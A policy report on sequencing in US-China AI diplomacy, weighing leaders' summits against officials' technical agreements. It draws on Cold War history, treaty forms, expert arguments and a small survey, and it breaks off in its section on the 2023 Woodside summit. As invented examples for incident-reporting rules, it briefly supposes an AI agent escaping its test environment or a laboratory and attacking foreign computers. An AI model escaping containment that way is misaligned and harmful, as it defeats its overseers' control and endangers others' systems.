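# Summit First or Agreement First: The Order of Leaders' Meetings and Technical Commitments in US-China AI Talks

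## What has to be put in order: meetings, mandates, concessions and agreements

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments say they want to contain some of its risks. Their officials have talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University on another risk, that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A US president and China's leader, Xi Jinping, have discussed AI at six meetings since November 2023, but those talks have produced few detailed commitments.

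Two governments that distrust each other but still want to limit the risks of AI have to decide who talks first. The leaders can meet first and then tell their officials to work out an agreement, or the officials can negotiate first and bring the leaders a finished text. A leader can also agree to meet without conditions or refuse until the other side has made a concession.

A leader-level meeting is called a summit, a word Winston Churchill brought into diplomacy in 1950. According to the historian John W. Young, scholars now use it for any meeting of heads of state or government. In this report, it usually means a meeting between the US president and the Chinese or Soviet leader. Negotiators below the leaders form the official level, which includes ministers and, under them, a working level of diplomats and technical specialists.

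For most of history rulers avoided meeting each other. The historian David Reynolds explains in a lecture on past summits that a visiting prince risked being murdered, and that travelling to another ruler's court looked like submission (Reynolds (2013), *Summit Diplomacy*). In the twentieth century aircraft made such meetings easy, and weapons that could destroy whole cities made them seem necessary. The problem of status never fully disappeared, and a government that thinks a meeting with its leader is valuable may try to demand concessions in return.

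### What a leader can do and what an official can do

Officials need a mandate, a leader's instruction to negotiate on a subject within certain limits. Without one, they can do little more than listen and report home. Under the State Department's manual for US diplomats, a mission abroad passes a foreign government's proposal to Washington and waits for instructions. The mandate for the new AI talks with China came from President Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the talks had begun at Trump's "direction" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

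A leader can also overrule ministries. Suppose Beijing offers to report AI accidents if Washington relaxes its export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The American official who handles accident reporting has no authority to relax the controls, and the official who does has no reason to care about accident reports. Only someone above both of them can agree to the trade or give a final refusal.

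Reynolds tells a story from 1962 that shows this power and its dangers. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to cancel Skybolt, a missile that Washington had promised to Britain, because it was not working. This was a reasonable judgement about a weapons programme, but the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, depended on Skybolt politically. At a summit in Nassau, he got the more advanced Polaris missile from President Kennedy instead. Kennedy and McNamara came to regret the deal, because France and Germany might now ask for Polaris as well.

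Officials can define terms, set thresholds and design checks. For a promise to warn the other side of "serious AI incidents", they would need to decide whether the term covers an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing, how many hours may pass before the call, and which office answers it. They would also need to work out how Beijing could find out that Washington had kept an incident quiet. Two leaders working through interpreters are unlikely to settle this in an hour, about the length of Trump and Xi's latest meeting. As Reynolds recounts, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the broad picture and left the details to their foreign ministers, who met about 40 times.

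Officials are working towards a technical agreement, meaning a commitment specific enough to carry out, which sets out who does what, when, and how the other side will know it has been done.

### Three possible orders

In the summit-first order, leaders meet before their officials have settled the contested points. They agree on a direction and give mandates to their officials, who may or may not work out the details later. The May 2026 decision to open an AI dialogue fits this pattern, since the two governments announced it while the agenda and participants were still unclear.

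In the agreement-first order, officials negotiate a text, and the leaders then meet to approve and announce it. Diplomats call a result prepared this way a deliverable. A deliverable can be a technical agreement, but many are only things that were ready in time for the meeting. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington, with the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta as a separate entry directly after the one on AI.

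In the third order, leaders and officials take turns, as they did in the US-China trade talks of 2026. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade. Their trade teams then worked out lower tariffs on US$30 billion of goods in each direction. In September the leaders endorsed that arrangement and ordered their governments to carry it out, and in November the board held its first meeting, by video. Each summit gave the officials a task and a deadline for showing progress.

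Few real cases are purely summit-first or agreement-first. Even the most hastily arranged summit needs an agenda and interpreters, and even the most patient working group has had approval from someone senior. The two orders differ in how much of the disagreement officials have already resolved when the leaders meet.

### Preparation and preconditions

Preparation means having a text, or most of one, ready before the leaders meet. A precondition is a concession that one side demands before it will agree to meet. People often confuse the two, as in the presidential debate of 26 September 2008. According to the transcript published by the Commission on Presidential Debates, John McCain attacked Barack Obama for being willing to meet Iran's president without preconditions. Obama answered, "There's a difference between preconditions and preparation." He wanted low-level talks first, but would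 not make Iran accept American demands as a condition of contact.

McCain called Obama's distinction between preparation and preconditions "parsing words", but his own examples conflated the two. Richard Nixon's trip to China followed visits by Henry Kissinger, which were preparation. Reagan, in McCain's telling, would not sit down with a Soviet leader until Gorbachev was ready to reform, which is much closer to a precondition. Obama's distinction does not answer McCain's better argument, that a president who meets a hostile leader face to face gives that leader legitimacy, however well the staff have prepared.

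Two invented examples show the difference for AI.

*Preparation.* Washington and Beijing want their leaders to announce that each country will warn the other when an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and attacks foreign computers. Officials spend three months on the draft. They agree on what counts as an escape and which offices will exchange the warnings, but the Americans want a deadline of 24 hours and the Chinese want 72. They leave the deadline blank for the leaders to decide.

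An example of a precondition would be Beijing announcing that Xi will not discuss AI with the US president until Washington lifts its export controls on a certain class of chip. China would offer nothing in return except the meeting.

A useful test is to imagine that the summit then fails. In the first example, both governments have lost some work but still have the draft. In the second, the United States has already given up its controls and received nothing in return. The second example also involves linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. A precondition need not involve linkage, since Beijing could have demanded a concession on AI safety instead.

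Preparing for a meeting can be hard to distinguish from setting preconditions for it. If one side refuses to fix a date until the draft contains a particular clause, it is using the preparation to extract a concession. Whether that demand is a precondition depends on what the other side gets in return elsewhere in the draft.

### How far the documents bind

Summits end in several kinds of document, and sometimes in none. The table runs from the most binding to the least.

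| Form | Whose words | What a government must do to get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | One text that both sides accept as law | Withdraw under the rules, or break international law |
| Joint statement | One text that both sides issue | Go back on its own published words |
| Parallel fact sheets | Two texts, coordinated but not identical | Point to its own version |
| Readout | One government's own account of the meeting | Say that it never endorsed the other side's account |
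| Spoken understanding | No agreed text | Deny it, or remember it differently |

Only the treaty creates a legal duty. The ranking of the other four is a judgement about how awkward it is to back out.

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Americans use the word only for agreements that need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents now seldom seek that consent. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, while Joe Biden had sent three in total by the end of 2022. A Senate-approved AI treaty with China therefore looks unlikely, and most of what follows concerns the lower rows of the table.

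A non-binding text can still be precise. The Basel Accords on banking create no duty in international law, but many countries base binding banking rules on them. A technical agreement on AI could work the same way. A non-binding text is also quicker to conclude. Bradley and colleagues explain that a US agency needs the State Department's approval before it negotiates a binding agreement and again before it concludes one, and that neither step applies to a non-binding text. This gives a president who wants something to announce within days a reason to prefer a non-binding text.

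A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that some texts called a "memorandum of understanding" do bind the United States, and it advises negotiators to avoid words such as "shall" and "agree" when they do not intend to create a legal duty. Even allies have disagreed about which documents are binding. In the 1990s the United States regarded certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain as binding, but those three governments did not.

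Parallel fact sheets have a different weakness, which is that the two versions may not match. In September 2026 both governments announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. The US fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, calls the talks the SI Dialogue, for "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange to take place "by" November. The Chinese list calls them the AI Dialogue and schedules the exchange to take place "in" November. The difference in preposition matters little here, but a similar mismatch in a deadline for reporting an accident would matter a great deal.

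A readout is one government's deliberately selective account of a meeting. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the White House's summary of the May 2026 Beijing summit left out Taiwan. In Beijing's readout of the same talks, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). A claim about what the leaders agreed is more reliable when it appears in both governments' accounts.

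Spoken understandings are the weakest form of agreement. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's state news agency reported only a broader remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports alongside Bessent's version. The two leaders may well have meant the same thing, but nobody outside the room can check. Reynolds gives a cautionary example from the months before the Iraq war, when Tony Blair came away from talks with George W. Bush believing that Bush would push for an Israeli-Palestinian settlement. Bush had put nothing on paper and never delivered it.

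### Who speaks on AI, and when the leaders have met

Neither government has a strong institution for negotiating about AI, and responsibility for the talks has shifted between agencies. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and the foreign ministry led for China, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. By September 2026 the trade negotiators had taken over, with Bessent representing the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng representing China, The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reported.

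The leaders have discussed AI at these meetings:

- November 2023: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, near San Francisco
- November 2024: Biden and Xi, Lima
- October 2025: Donald Trump and Xi, South Korea
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, Beijing
- September 2026: Trump and Xi, Washington
- November 2026: Trump and Xi, Shenzhen

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

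To tell whether the order of talks made any difference, one has to look beyond the dates and ask the same five questions about each case, whether it concerns AI, nuclear weapons or the climate. What had officials settled before the leaders met? What did either side demand as a condition for meeting? What did the leaders settle themselves? What did officials do afterwards? How long did the result last? The last answer needs some care, because a new government can abandon an agreement for reasons unrelated to whether leaders or officials talked first.

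## The arguments for meeting first and for agreeing first

Almost everyone who writes about US-China AI talks wants both leaders and officials involved. They disagree about the order mostly because they disagree about what is holding the talks back. People who want leaders to meet first think officials lack instructions and AI is moving too fast to wait for them. People who want officials to reach agreement first think leaders know too little to agree on anything useful and will announce whatever is ready on the day. Some in Washington expect neither order to work until China has stronger reasons to bargain.

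### Leaders first

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, made the best-known case for starting with the leaders. Henry Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard, and their article came out a month before Biden met Xi near San Francisco. They based their argument on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb, and AI development is harder for a rival to observe than missiles are to count. Speed is the most important difference for the order of talks. Nuclear arms control took decades, but they thought that limits on AI had to come before each country built the technology into its security structure. Some experts were then saying that machines might begin to set their own objectives within five years, so Kissinger and Allison ruled out "lengthy negotiations".

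They therefore wanted Biden and Xi to talk in private. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The two leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists to inform their next conversation. The group would be modeled on Track II talks, in which experts meet unofficially and do not speak for their governments.

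The need for speed only partly supports meeting first. A meeting saves time if it spares officials a long argument about what to discuss, but it does not shorten the technical work. Officials would still have to define what counts as a dangerous model and find a way to check for one. If Kissinger and Allison are right about how hard AI is to observe, checking will be harder than it was for missiles.

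An episode in the same article is a better argument for involving leaders early. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would be the only owner of atomic weapons. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan outright. Moscow did not accept its premise, so better drafting would not have saved it. Kissinger and Allison conclude from this that great powers will not hand over control of a decisive technology. The episode also shows that officials can spend months on a text that the other side's leader would have refused immediately.

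Leaders may also want an agreement for reasons that no ministry shares. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, appealed to Trump's promise to be a peacemaker and argued that an "AI deal" with China could define his legacy. A president who wants such a deal badly enough will overrule departments that object, even though some of their objections may be sound.

Chinese negotiating practice offers another reason to hold the leaders' meeting first. The political scientist Lucian Pye observed that Chinese negotiators like to agree on general principles early and leave the details for later. If so, a summit that produces only principles may look like a failure to Americans and a normal first stage to the Chinese. Richard Solomon's *Chinese political negotiating behavior, 1967-1984* (RAND, 1995) gives some support to the idea of stages. It found that Chinese officials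 took negotiations through a carefully managed series of well-defined steps, an approach Solomon called distinctive but not unique.

Solomon had better evidence than most people who write about national styles, because he worked from the official negotiating record. The government at first classified his study for that reason, according to the publisher of a later edition, *Pursuing Interests Through ‘Old Friends’*. But the record ends in 1984 and covers years when Washington and Beijing were trying to normalise relations, whereas they are now competing over the technology they want to discuss.

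Pye's explanations for the habit should also make an American negotiator careful, because all three describe advantages for China. *Negotiating with Chinese Companies*, a guide for companies by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, summarises them. First, concessions are easier to extract while the details are still open. Second, an agreed principle can turn into an agreed goal, and the Chinese side can then insist that every later discussion serve it. Third, if the talks go badly, the Chinese side can cite the principle to support a charge of bad faith.

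This could happen with AI. When China confirmed the new AI dialogue in May 2026, its Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the purpose was for AI to contribute to the "common welfare of the international community", according to the news site Domino Theory. If a US president endorsed that phrase at a summit, Chinese officials could later argue that American limits on chip sales violate it. American negotiators who accept principles first because the talks will not start otherwise would be wise to keep those principles narrow.

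### What leaders learn face to face

The plan for a private talk assumes that two leaders can learn something about each other that their governments do not already know. Many scholars of international relations doubt this. A leader will promise to cooperate whether or not he intends to keep his word, so the promise is "cheap talk" that reveals nothing about his intentions. On this view, governments should look for "costly signals", meaning actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take.

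In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) studied how Neville Chamberlain judged German sincerity in the late 1930s and how Reagan judged Soviet intentions in the late 1980s. They looked more briefly at Kennedy's meeting with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961. They found that leaders rely to an important extent on their personal impressions as well as on costly signals. They presented the cases as a test of whether the theory was plausible, so the cases cannot show how often such impressions are correct. Chamberlain's impression of German sincerity was disastrously wrong, and the Vienna case shows that a meeting can also leave a leader with a worse opinion of the other side.

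The political scientist Marcus Holmes goes further, arguing in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013) that people who meet in person can convey information and empathise with each other in ways that make cooperation more likely. He draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch somebody else act. He extended the argument in a 2018 book whose cases include Gorbachev's meetings with Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the Camp David talks and Munich.

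William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* lists sceptics' ordinary objections: leaders lie, they change their minds, and regimes fall. A review by de Posch (2018) adds that most sources on diplomacy are insiders' personal reflections, from which it is hard to generalise. Leaders also often meet because relations are already improving, so a meeting and the cooperation that follows it may have the same cause. Laboratory work on how people read each other is also limited evidence about two heads of state, each with an interpreter and a briefing book.

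Even scholars who believe in trust between leaders find it rare. Nicholas Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies* examines three pairs of hostile states, and H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* notes that only one case ended in both trust and agreement. Stein, a reviewer in the roundtable, called the conditions for such trust "extraordinarily demanding". Both leaders must be open to the idea that they are in a security dilemma, in which each side arms out of fear and so frightens the other into arming too.

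By meeting Xi, Trump might learn whether Xi personally worries about losing control of AI and would spend political capital on preventing it. No other Chinese official could tell him that with the same authority. He could not find out whether a Chinese laboratory had tested its latest model properly, because Xi probably would not know. Learning Xi's views and intentions is a smaller benefit than Holmes claims for face-to-face diplomacy, but it is close to what Kissinger and Allison wanted from the private talk.

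### Officials first

Dean Rusk made the classic argument against summits a year before he became Kennedy's secretary of state. In *The President*, Rusk (1960) compared summit diplomacy to a habit-forming drug that a prudent doctor prescribes rarely and with safeguards. Some of his worries, such as the president being out of reach while abroad, are now dated, but his points about negotiation hold up better.

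He first argued that a negotiator has to know the subject down to its smallest details, including why a text uses an obscure word and how far it would be safe to clarify it. A president can learn a subject that well only by neglecting the rest of the job. This objection is stronger for AI, because the details include how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Rusk also explained why diplomats prefer to negotiate *ad referendum*, or subject to approval from home. An envoy can suggest an idea one day and withdraw it the next without committing anyone. When two leaders meet, Rusk wrote, "the court of last resort is in session", and a mistake is much harder to take back. The press treats the meeting like a football match, and the public hopes for a breakthrough. He thought this produced at worst an illusion of victory and at best a pretence that the leaders had achieved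 something. He was no more impressed by agreement in principle, quoting George Marshall, an earlier secretary of state, who said it "just means that we haven't agreed yet".

Rusk countered the claim that leaders can decide quickly with what he called the Woodrow Wilson Effect, the problem that a president has to be able to deliver at home what he promises abroad. The same problem would arise if a president offered Beijing looser chip controls, because members of Congress are trying to write tougher ones into law.

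The best reply to Rusk, now as in his day, is that some governments keep all real authority at the top. People said then that anyone who wanted to negotiate with the Soviet Union had to talk to Khrushchev. Rusk did not see why the United States should rearrange its government to suit Khrushchev's habits, and he asked whether Khrushchev had no senior colleague he trusted to represent him.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) identifies Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as a potential key figure in the AI talks because he is close to Xi and has influence over the bodies that regulate the internet and handle security. An envoy like him could negotiate without a summit. By September 2026, though, China's representative was He Lifeng, whose main fields are finance and trade.

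Rusk was less absolute than his drug comparison suggests. He accepted that a summit could confirm an agreement reached elsewhere or keep two sides talking while a crisis cooled, and he declined to criticise the one summit already arranged. He also allowed that Khrushchev might need summits to change policy inside the Soviet system. This last exception is a large one, because if Xi needs a meeting with the US president before he can tell the army or the security ministries to cooperate, officials cannot reach an agreement first.

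### The people who know and the people who decide

Rusk assumed that capable officials were available. Asia Society doubts this for AI. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that few people can both evaluate advanced models and commit their government to anything.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing advanced models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. AI companies let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence agency it would be an awkward partner for early talks with Beijing.

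China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in international AI talks, but according to Asia Society it lacks the technical staff to assess models and the rank to direct the ministries that run AI policy. The closest thing CAISI has to a Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. An American official who wanted to compare test results would have to work out which institute to contact and whether it had the authority to represent anyone else.

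The analysis's main claim about summits is therefore that when leaders endorse talks without capable agencies to support them, they create "a channel, not a process". The two sides can communicate, but nobody can use the channel to define a threshold or follow up on a promise. Asia Society blames this for the fate of the 2024 Geneva talks, which did not survive the change of US president, though other accounts say the American side did bring technical experts.

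This argument weakens the case for agreeing first as well as the case for meeting first. If no official on either side has both the knowledge and the authority, officials cannot finish an agreement before the leaders meet. A leader would first have to decide which agency is in charge. Asia Society hopes that the dialogue will push both governments to build what they lack, and it expects even a loose set of arrangements to take at least one to two years. Kissinger and Allison would answer that there isn't that much time.

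One way around the problem is to ask officials for something easier than an agreement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing risks. Neither side would offer anything in exchange for a promise from the other. The two sides might eventually discuss red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust.

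The idea of "parallel" work comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each country takes the safety measures it thinks are good for itself and tells the other what it has learned. Sheehan recognises that safety techniques can also make models more capable, and suggests weighing the two effects. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth sharing, even with an adversary. If direct exchange looked too risky, the specialists could discuss only broader approaches to testing.

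MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. They argue that each government already thought humans should make the decision to use those weapons, and that the negotiation concerned only when and where to say so. The statement was modest, and it also shows the limit of parallel work, which covers only what each country would do alone. An American company might be willing to delay a dangerous model only if its Chinese rivals delayed theirs. In that case the two governments would have to bargain, because sharing test methods would not get either side to wait.

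This approach still has a role for summits. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Trump-Xi meeting of May 2026 with restarting the official talks that they now want specialists to take over. They also want Washington to send senior officials along with the experts, so that the talks do not stall because one delegation is political and the other technical.

### Changing the terms first

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, thinks the order of meetings matters less than the balance of power between the two sides. In 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can catch up. In his view, China therefore fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists getting dangerous models, and it treats safety talks as a way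 to gain access to American technology. He expects China to reject any meaningful limit as long as this is so, and he argues that nobody could verify such a limit even if China accepted it.

He saw three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that China behaved well after catching up. It could wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperation. Or it could tighten the controls and widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, which was the option he favored. He estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms that year, so closing the loopholes that let it get American chips would hurt. If China saw itself falling far behind, it would have reason to want even modest limits on American AI, and it would honor an agreement because the US could use its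 better models to detect cheating.

McGuire would still hold talks in the meantime, provided that they covered only safety and excluded export controls. China could join without conceding anything first, so this is not a precondition, but China would bargain from a weaker position.

Bessent seems to agree about the value of a lead. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC during the May summit that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. The AI company Anthropic also supports tighter controls, arguing that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before making them safe. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group objected that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive the anger that "sharper competitive denial" would cause.

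The nuclear record is a more serious problem for McGuire's argument. In Kissinger and Allison's account, the Soviet arsenal had grown so large by 1969 that American strategists had to rethink doctrines from the period of US superiority, and the first treaties limiting missile launchers and missile defences came in 1972. If weakness brought rivals to the table, the main limits on nuclear arsenals should date from the years of American superiority. China's behaviour fits the same pattern. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now working on AI safety, pointed out in 2026 that China appears to be building towards nuclear parity and declining to negotiate while it is behind.

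McGuire partly answers this by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and a limited ban on nuclear tests in 1963, well before parity and nine months after the Cuban crisis. But he says fear produced those agreements, and he does not want to wait for a scare. His plan also depends on the United States accepting limits on its own AI when it has the least need to, and many people would advise an American president with a two-year lead to keep it.

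### Chips for safety

The opposite way to change the terms is to offer a concession. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, defines a "chips for safety" deal as one in which the United States eases export controls on advanced AI chips and China commits to stronger safety measures in return. This is linkage, and on the American side only the president could approve it.

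The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider such a trade. According to Domino Theory, he told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States should not rule out giving them up. McGuire agrees that the controls leak but concludes that Washington should fix them.

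Beijing has asked for looser chip controls several times, though it has not always offered anything on safety in return. In August 2025 it wanted them as part of a trade deal, as Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reported. Its delegation had also complained about the existing controls at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva.

Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Washington should reject the trade in 2026 as it did in 2024. He says little about why, but the rest of his article suggests a reason. China now takes extreme risks more seriously for its own sake. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his own company's. If China wants dangerous models tested anyway, the United States does not need to offer anything in return for its attendance.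 Singer proposes that the two sides begin by discussing how to test models, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialist biological knowledge that could raise the danger, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

Another weakness of the trade is that Washington cannot get American chips back once they are running in a Chinese data centre, while China could quietly let its safety promises lapse a year later. A deal could reduce this problem by releasing chips in stages as China carried out each measure, but somebody would have to verify the measures, and nobody knows how to do that well.

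Meanwhile, Washington has allowed some chip sales to China without getting the safety commitments it might have traded them for. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that US companies could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). FDD also reported that the Chinese authorities would limit sales of some of the approved chips. This complicates both sides' arguments, because it suggests that Beijing may value access to American chips less than either Mallaby or McGuire assumes.

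### The temptation to sign something

R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before the May 2026 summit. The paper supports dialogue but opposes signing anything. It warns of finance ministries negotiating commitments and metrics that "look like deliverables from a summit" in a field where cheating is easy to hide. A compliant AI research programme looks the same from outside as one that is breaking the rules, so an agreement would hold back the honest party while the other gained.

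R Street offers two historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and when Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the other navies had spent years designing around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

These examples support the fear of unverifiable limits better than the fear of summits. Ministers and diplomats negotiated both treaties, so neither shows leaders rushing into a bad text. Verification was not the main problem with the naval treaty, since battleships are hard to hide and Japan left openly. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closer parallel to AI, but it is also a warning to the agreement-first side, because it shows that specialists can work on a text for years and still include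 no way to detect cheating.

Kimmel gives a better example of the pressure on summits in the promise on commercial hacking that Xi and Obama made during Xi's 2015 state visit. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Kimmel still sees a use for leaders' involvement, because a public statement from them gives officials "top-cover", or political protection from colleagues and legislators who might attack them for working with a rival. Leaders can provide this by meeting early, without signing any limit.

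### A survey of thirteen people

Kimmel also tried to find out which subjects such officials could usefully discuss, in a survey carried out at the research organisation GovAI and published before the September 2026 summit. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety. They gave each of twelve possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how likely a government dialogue was to make meaningful progress on it and one for how important it was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

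The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of success: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, controls on models for biosecurity, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

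Thirteen people are too few to show what American negotiators in general believe. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would move by more than half a point, enough to reorder topics with similar scores. Kimmel found the former officials through professional connections, and the other group through connections and referrals, so people with similar experiences may be over-represented. The officials were also all American, and Beijing might be interested in a topic they consider hopeless or uninterested in one they consider promising.

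The survey is more useful as a set of expert interviews. It shows that people who want these talks to succeed can agree on what matters but disagree about what is possible, and that the pessimists are the ones who have negotiated with Chinese officials. Their experience may make them right, or it may mislead them because it comes from talks on older subjects, where the two countries had fewer fears in common. The respondents did not rate the order of meetings, so neither camp can cite them as support. But if the former officials are right, those who want agreement first should start with a very short list of commitments.

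### A demand as a test of seriousness

There is a respectable argument for demanding prior proof that a meeting would be worthwhile, although Rusk thought it sounded "a bit lame" when Americans said they needed such proof. A calculation with invented numbers shows both how the argument works and how it goes wrong.

Suppose that one government cannot tell whether its counterpart is serious about an agreement. The photographs and prestige of a meeting are worth 2 to any counterpart. A serious counterpart also sees an even chance of an agreement worth 10 to it, so it values the meeting at 2 + (½ × 10) = 7. An unserious counterpart expects no agreement, so it values the meeting at 2.

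Now the first government demands a concession before it will meet. If the counterpart loses less than 2 by conceding, both types will concede and the first government learns nothing about which type it faces. If the counterpart loses more than 7, both types will refuse. If the loss is between 2 and 7, only a serious counterpart will concede, so the first government can tell the two types apart.

This works as long as the counterpart can yield in private. Suppose instead that it has to yield in public, and that its leader loses another 4 at home by looking weak. The serious counterpart can then accept a demand of at most 3, because 3 + 4 = 7.

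| | Unserious counterpart | Serious counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the meeting | 2 | 7 |
| Largest demand it will meet in private | 2 | 7 |
| Largest demand it will meet in public | None | 3 |

A public demand of 5 prevents every meeting, including the worthwhile ones, although the same demand made privately would have worked. Worse, the government that made it is likely to take the refusal as proof that the other side was never serious. A public demand can be very small and still screen out an unserious counterpart, because even a token concession carries the penalty of 4, which is more than the meeting is worth to that counterpart.

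There is some evidence that leaders read costly actions in roughly this way. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament that tested two kinds of signal: spending resources that one cannot recover, and making a commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Both affected how the politicians judged another side's resolve. But resolve means readiness to stand firm, not a sincere wish to cooperate, so the result supports the example only loosely.

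The arithmetic leaves out much, including time. Suppose that the two governments argue about the demand for a year, and AI advances so far that an agreement is worth only 6. The serious counterpart now values the meeting at 2 + (½ × 6) = 5, and the largest public demand it would accept falls from 3 to 1. A demand of 3 would have secured a meeting at the start of the year but would not at the end.

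The example also assumes that seriousness is fixed before anyone meets, though a meeting might change a leader's mind, and that a humiliating demand does not lower the chance of agreement afterwards. It sets the value of prestige at 2 for both types, but an isolated government might value a photograph with the US president at 8, and would then give up more for the meeting than a serious government would. A willingness to give something up shows only that the counterpart wants an agreement. A government that plans to sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, may want one just as much.

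## Biden and Xi on AI, 2023 to 2024

The first round of US-China AI talks began on 15 November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and told their governments to discuss AI. They did not settle what the talks should cover. Officials met once, in Geneva six months later, and the meeting went badly. A year after Woodside, the two leaders met in Lima and endorsed a single sentence about nuclear weapons.

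### Woodside, November 2023

Before the summit, a senior official told reporters that the White House was starting with the leaders because Xi had gathered so much personal power that lower-level diplomacy often achieved little, according to BenarNews' *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* (2023).

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had been meeting Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, since May 2023, and several US cabinet secretaries had also met their counterparts before the summit. Sullivan credited these meetings with laying the foundation for it (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). But the meetings covered the whole relationship, and on AI the leaders agreed only that their governments would talk.

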